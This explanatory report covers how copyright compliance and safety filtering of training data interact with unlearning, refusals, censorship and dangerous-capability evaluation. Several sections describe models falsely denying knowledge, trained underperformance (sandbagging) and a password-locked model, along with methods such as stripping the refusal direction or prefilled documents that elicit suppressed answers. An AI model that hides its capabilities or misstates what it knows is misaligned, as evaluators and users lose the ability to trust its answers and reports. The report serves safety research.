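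DETER's factor of 20 still leaves a small amount of medical text, about two million tokens (perhaps fifteen novels) instead of 100,000. Someone who had downloaded the model could train it on that much very quickly. When tested on medical questions rather than on predicting medical text, Glarou and Jaggi's model was no better protected by the end of the attack than one with token-level filtering. The encouraging result for the safety team is the trend with model size, if it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

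### Whether lawful data makes a safer model

Hernández-Cano and colleagues present the Apertus legal filters partly as a safety measure. They reason that anyone who downloads a model can undo its safety training, so protection has to begin with the data. *Deep Ignorance* supports that reasoning. But the Apertus filters removed sites that had opted out, email addresses, bank account numbers and abusive language, and none of them targeted hazardous knowledge. Apertus also did worse than most other fully open models on HarmBench, but this is weak evidence about what the filters removed, because HarmBench mostly measures a model's willingness to go along with harmful requests.

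An open license has nothing to do with whether a paper is dangerous. Research funders often require open licenses, so the Common Pile includes a large archive of biomedical papers. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, used its medical papers to put medical knowledge back into their filtered models. An attacker would want these same papers, although they carry the least copyright risk. A developer that switches from ordinary web text to openly licensed text may also increase the share of research papers in its training data. In a controlled comparison by Kandpal and colleagues, small models trained on openly licensed text did better on academic and science questions than those trained on a leading web collection.

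Leaving one protected text out of the training data rarely keeps its facts out. After Fan and colleagues excluded the *New York Times* and other sites that had opted out, the share of documents containing a long passage from a *Times* article fell by only about a quarter, because other sites had republished the articles. Accuracy on questions about the articles' facts fell from 28.9% to 27.5%. Both scores are low, so the small model they used is a poor test of how much a large one would lose. Still, a safety team that removed a single virology paper could expect the same problem, since reviews and later papers would repeat its findings. *Deep Ignorance* got its results by removing nearly everything on the subject, which no copyright claim would require.

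Even when developers leave copyrighted works out of the training data, a model can learn to reproduce characters from them. CommonCanvas, for example, learned to draw Mickey Mouse from photographs people had taken themselves. A developer might argue independent creation, an American defense for people who produce a similar work without copying. Bogen and colleagues are skeptical of such arguments. The photographs gave the training process access to the character, and courts treat access as evidence of copying.

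Models can also infer facts that no document in their training data states. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. They found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models. Rathi and Radford recall a related surprise with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

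It's hard to say how far this weakens safety filtering. The 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently could not reconstruct the missing biology from the textbooks they had read. A much stronger model might, because it reasons better and needs fewer clues. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models grow, which is evidence against this, but they measured how well models predict medical text and answer exam questions, and their largest model was too weak to do much reasoning. The developer should therefore test each new model for the excluded knowledge rather than rely on results from the last one.

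Leaving out books and papers can also make a model less safe. The medical sites that opted out include sources people would want a chatbot to use for health advice, and the compliant model was worse at rejecting false claims. Safety filters do similar damage. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The rest might include articles that help nurses recognize an outbreak. If medical publishers opt out while openly licensed virology stays in, the model gives poorer medical advice but retains as much information about pathogens as before.

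### Old books and machine-written text

Developers who give up protected text tend to replace it with older text. But books from before 1929 contain a good deal of open racism and sexism, and a medical manual from 1900 may recommend mercury for syphilis. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett and colleagues addressed the prejudice by labeling text for bias over race, gender, religion and disability, and for violence and abuse, so that developers could train filters on the labeled text. The Apertus team used these labels to build classifiers in several languages and dropped the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

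Kandpal and colleagues used a classifier trained on modern internet comments, which would presumably catch insults more easily than a polite Victorian essay arguing that other races are inferior. How much harm such text does depends on how much of it there is. Comma's good scores on academic questions suggest that old books did not badly distort its knowledge, but those tests do not measure prejudice.

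Another option is to have a language model write the replacement text. The Common Pile leaves out such text because it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open license on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. The model could also reproduce passages it has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. If a developer asked it for ten thousand stories about young wizards, some could contain Rowling's sentences, and the next model would learn them from a file labeled "synthetic". The developer can check the stories against an index of protected books, but the check would miss borrowed plots and characters.

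Synthetic text can carry hazardous knowledge in the same way. A biology textbook written by a model trained on the virology papers may explain what the safety team left out. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous biology documents with deliberate errors, hoping to mislead any model trained on the result. Training on these documents instead often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

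### Child sexual abuse material

Legal and safety reasons both favor excluding all child sexual abuse material from training data. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, every photograph records the abuse of a real child, and no developer has a legitimate reason to train on it. Yet it has turned up in training data. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion using LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained more than 3,000 links to suspected abuse material, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them.

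LAION, the German nonprofit that made the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child-protection organizations. Matching against such lists means staff don't have to view the images, which may be illegal, but it finds only images that someone has already identified. Releasing the cleaned version did not remove copies of the original list or change models that developers had already trained on it.

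Bogen and colleagues mention abuse material as a case where removal may be necessary but still not sufficient, because image generators combine things they learned separately. A generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. If it has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from legal adult pornography, it may be able to combine those too. The Stanford report made the same point and cautioned that the abuse images in LAION-5B may have added little to what models could already produce this way.

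Thorn, an American child-protection charity, therefore advises developers to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set. For most image generators, the practical choice is to leave out the adult content, since removing every image of a child would also remove family photographs and many pictures of schools. Developers still need filters on prompts and images, because some adult content will get past any classifier and people can fine-tune a published model on more of it. Developers must delete child sexual abuse images whether or not doing so changes what the model can generate.

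## Checking the effects on honesty, refusals and safety evaluation

A fix that works can still have side effects. It may lead the model to deny having information it has, change what it refuses on unrelated subjects, or cause safety tests to understate how dangerous it is. The lawsuit that prompted the fix may also give the developer reasons to keep outsiders from checking for these effects. The developer can test for most of them before release, but ordinary benchmark scores won't reveal them.

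### Denying what the model knows

A chatbot can decline to recite a novel by saying that it won't, or by falsely claiming that it has never heard of the book. Most users can't tell that the claim is false. A developer may unintentionally train a model to give such answers, especially with methods that replace the targeted material with something plausible, as the 2023 *Harry Potter* experiment did.

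The best evidence comes from China, where developers have to suppress political content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. They also require providers to make their services more accurate and reliable. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must apply for a security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023).

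A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these duties. According to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, developers must sample each data source, reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter all training data. The standard lists subversion and separatism as risks, alongside discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

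To test refusals, the developer builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. In a spot check of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse every question about China.

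The catalog entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the standard as "recommended", but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the registration process for public chatbots. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. CSET also translated the draft of a companion standard on training data, as *Cybersecurity Technology*. That draft treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

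None of these rules require companies to train models to make false statements, but the two-sided test may push them to do so. On a question about Uyghur culture, both a refusal and a frank answer could count against the developer, so the official account is the safest response. This is only a guess about companies' reasoning. Qwen3, the main model in the research below, came out months before the standard took effect, but after the February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds.

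Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five non-Chinese models refused less than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

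The gap in refusals was smaller on less sensitive subjects, which points to censorship more than to weak technology. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the gap. Decades of censorship have also kept some events off the Chinese web, so a model may get them wrong because they were missing from its training data, not because it was trained to conceal them.

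Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether censored models still had the suppressed knowledge. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. As correct answers, they used over 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, gave repeatedly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked these facts and later scored the responses.

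When asked normally, Qwen3-32B refused about 6% of the time, but 37% of its responses contradicted at least one of the facts, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers chose the questions that Qwen answered worst, so these numbers don't show how often it misleads ordinary users.

The researchers then tried several ways of getting the model to answer truthfully. The simplest was to instruct it to be honest. They also put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one, fine-tuned the model on honest answers about other subjects, and used versions with the internal direction associated with refusal removed from the weights. In another method, they gave the model an unfinished document instead of a chat, in which a censored Chinese AI had just avoided the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.

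The table pools ten responses to each question. A fact counts as revealed if more responses stated it correctly than contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts revealed | Qwen3-32B: facts contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts revealed | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
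| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Refusal direction taken out | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Sixteen truthful examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Unfinished document | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |

None of these methods used material about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the weights. Later training had suppressed these facts without removing them, much as Meta's training hid the books in Llama. Some of the methods seem to work more by disrupting the suppression than by encouraging honesty, since sample conversations unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples.

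The results carried over to much larger models. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15 to 83 with the unfinished document and to 77 with the truthful examples. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27 to 76 with the unfinished document and to 51 with the truthful examples. No method eliminated false answers entirely.

Detecting the false answers was easier. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own response as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the two models scored 86% and 83%, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% and 96% on the same responses. Asking a model to confess right after it answered was less reliable. Qwen3-32B scored 75% this way, but the smaller model scored 34%, because it confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. The researchers left out responses that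 were hard to classify, so a monitor in real use would probably do worse.

A developer can run a similar check on its own chatbot. After training the chatbot to decline requests for the novel, the developer asks it many times whether it knows the book and who wrote it, then has it grade those answers in a separate conversation. If the chatbot sometimes says it knows the book and sometimes denies it, the refusal training has probably gone wrong. The developer can then rewrite the training examples so that the chatbot openly declines to provide the text.

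Testers also need to look for what an answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright but often dropped or softened sensitive material, some of which had appeared in its reasoning. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, more recently tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time.

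Political censorship is a harsher case than copyright. If a publisher wants a chatbot to stop reciting its novel, the chatbot can comply without saying anything false about the book. Demands to suppress facts, such as a patient's diagnosis or the steps for growing a pathogen, are closer to political censorship.

Some models may hide an answer so consistently that questioning them doesn't reveal it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) instead reads the answer from the model's activations. The method borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it.

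Dingeto's version starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each question, it takes the activations for the right option and subtracts the average for the wrong ones. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction w. On a new question, each option j with activations x_j gets the score

r_j = x_j · w

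and the option with the highest score is the one the model recognizes as correct.

Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. A method that needs access to a model's internals still picked out the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% for guessing. The method can fail if a model is trained to beat it, as it did when Dingeto trained a model to flatten the signal and the readings fell to the level seen on questions the model didn't know.

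### Refusals that shift elsewhere

Developers sometimes need to remove refusals as well as add them. If the chatbot has started refusing to quote Dickens, an engineer might train it to stop. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured how far such a change can spread in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They used NPO to make two models, each with seven billion weights, unlearn refusals in one area, then counted refusals in seven areas.

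Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited effects. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 6%, and its refusals in a broad category called "safety" fell from 94% to 64%, but the other areas changed little. Removing the safety refusals did much more damage. The last column of the table shows the results of adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training.

| Model and area | Original refusal rate | After removing safety refusals | With examples from other areas |
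|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% |
| Mistral, bias | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen, safety (the target) | 98% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62% | 70% |

The added examples restored most of Mistral's lost refusals on cybersecurity, but both models recovered less than a third of their lost refusals on bias. Mushtaq and colleagues' conclusion that the examples can largely restore lost refusals therefore doesn't hold for bias. A developer might not notice the problem, since Qwen's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, only fell from 71.7% to 71.5%.

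A narrow change can also have helpful effects beyond its target. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained models to stop giving harmful answers to 100 requests, then tested them on 100 different ones. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 68% of the unseen requests when handwritten jailbreaks were used. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 54%, and an unlearning method based on NPO to 0.8%.

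As a side effect, refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to about 30%. These questions were chosen to look dangerous, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. Circuit breaking did almost as well against the jailbreaks, and the model refused only 5% of the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues had less success with open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Such texts draw on scattered ideas and have no fixed set of steps to unlearn.

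In both studies, the changes seem to spread to content that the model represents similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers on different subjects have similar activations in a model and share steps and phrases. In Mistral, the cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with safety, while safety overlapped with every other area. This matches where the refusals occurred. With only two interventions to compare, the evidence is suggestive at best.

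If the explanation is right, unlearning one novel should have little effect on other novels, while training a model to refuse "copyrighted text" could easily affect Dickens too. The side effects of unlearning facts seem to fall in between. When Dingeto made a model unlearn cybersecurity, the method's success at finding right answers also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. A patch can affect subjects it wasn't meant to and still miss the same fact in different words, as the tests with indirect questions showed.

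Engineers have some control over how unlearning affects a model's refusals. In *Beyond Forgetting*, unlearning that pushed a model's activations in a random direction barely affected its refusals. Pushing the activations toward refusal gave a refusal score of 37.5 on harmless requests, compared with 9.6 for a random direction. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

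Limiting an edit to the weights most involved in one kind of refusal doesn't fully contain its effects, which spread to neighboring categories in *C-ΔΘ* (2026). The cause may lie partly in pretraining, which a developer can't redo. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models learned two simple copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. Models whose pretraining had balanced the two tasks often refused the other task as well, while those with an unbalanced mix mostly refused only the intended one.

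Narrow training can also have worse effects than shifting refusals. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mushtaq and colleagues use the term for the milder problem of lost refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the full effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it.

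Some models may be more vulnerable from the start. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterward. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, so a developer can't yet work out the effect of a change in advance.

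Developers can check each change by running the same requests before and after it, including requests on unrelated subjects. Half should be requests the model ought to refuse, and half requests it ought to answer. The two question banks in China's standard are a sensible design for this, though the questions would need to be different. For the publisher's complaint, the bank of requests to answer would include requests for Dickens, plot summaries and text the user has pasted in.

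### Danger tests that read too low

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. A low score may mean the model lacks the knowledge, or that something is stopping it from answering. The difference matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights.

A copyright filter could lower a model's score on a safety evaluation. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a biology test, and the filter blocks a fifth of its correct answers because they resemble published papers. An evaluator who marks blocked responses as wrong would report a score of 56%. Evaluators should therefore count refusals and blocked responses separately from wrong answers, and test the model without its filters.

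Dingeto's method can detect some suppression. It found the right answer 93% of the time on a model that hid its ability unless the prompt contained a password, and 90% of the time on a model treated with circuit breaking. Zhang and colleagues class circuit breaking as unlearning because it makes harmful answers extremely improbable, but Dingeto's result suggests the model still has the knowledge.

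After RMU, the method's success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% success rate on questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto calls this erasure, meaning that no prompt or password brings the ability back, but accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it, as it did in Deeb and Roger's tests. As with other probes, a low reading after RMU is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

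Developers now often test for dangerous capabilities using versions of a model that don't have its refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests. This prevents refusal training from hiding what a model can do, but it wouldn't reveal knowledge that unlearning had made inaccessible.

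OpenAI ran a more demanding test in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks to make it as dangerous as they could. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for danger. The result depends on how well OpenAI's staff simulated an attacker, and fine-tuning methods have presumably improved since.

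Auditors find it hard to tell a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming. In a 2025 exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training restored the hidden abilities, sometimes with a single correct example. But it could also improve models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

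In a danger test, it matters less whether fine-tuning uncovered an old skill or quickly taught a new one, because an attacker can use the skill either way. The developer should report the score after fine-tuning next to the score ordinary users would see, and base any decision to publish the weights on the fine-tuned score.

### What outsiders can check

Copyright suits give developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper. Meta's Llama 2 paper, released the same month, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available material. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, but a cautious lawyer would have advised Meta to disclose less.

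This secrecy also makes safety work harder. Without access to the training data, outside evaluators can't easily tell whether a model solved a test question or had seen the answer. They also can't choose reliable comparison text for a memorization test.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, calls for the names of large public datasets, descriptions of other kinds of data and a list of the most heavily scraped websites, normally the top 10% of domains. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

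California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to summarize the datasets used to develop their generative models. They must state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information and whether they bought or licensed any of it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

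Neither law requires a list of individual documents. An outsider might learn that a model's data included a large archive of biomedical papers, but not whether the safety team had removed the virology papers. Still, the summaries could help an evaluator decide what to test for, and a company that describes its data falsely takes a legal risk.

Lawsuits sometimes force companies to hand over records they would not otherwise publish. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the general duty to keep the logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

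Such logs can show how often real users receive protected text, which laboratory tests cannot. A safety team could use similar logs to measure how often people get dangerous answers. But the order gave safety researchers no access, and it meant that someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation could no longer rely on it being gone.

Researchers who want to test a company's model without permission have little legal protection in the United States. American copyright law forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior, but the Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and control over accounts, which the exemption wouldn't change. That seems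 right, since a company could still have suspended a tester's account.

Testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is harder still, because making such an image is a crime even for a tester. British developers therefore risked prosecution by running these tests. In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defense for approved testers, including AI companies and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The defense would let approved developers find this problem before releasing a model.

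Legal compliance can also give the safety team better tools. To honor opt-outs and answer complaints, a developer has to know where its documents came from. China's standard requires a company to record details such as the date and source of data it collects itself, and assessors check at least 1,000 items. With records like these, a safety team could find papers from virology journals and leave them out of the next model's training data. It could also reuse much of the opt-out software, though it would need its own list of what to remove.

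A settlement can require a developer to delete the same evidence. Anthropic agreed to delete its pirated books, and other developers may have to do the same. If the terms allow it, a developer should first save a list of the titles and a digital fingerprint of each file. Otherwise the safety team may have no way to find out later whether the deleted books included a manual on growing pathogens.
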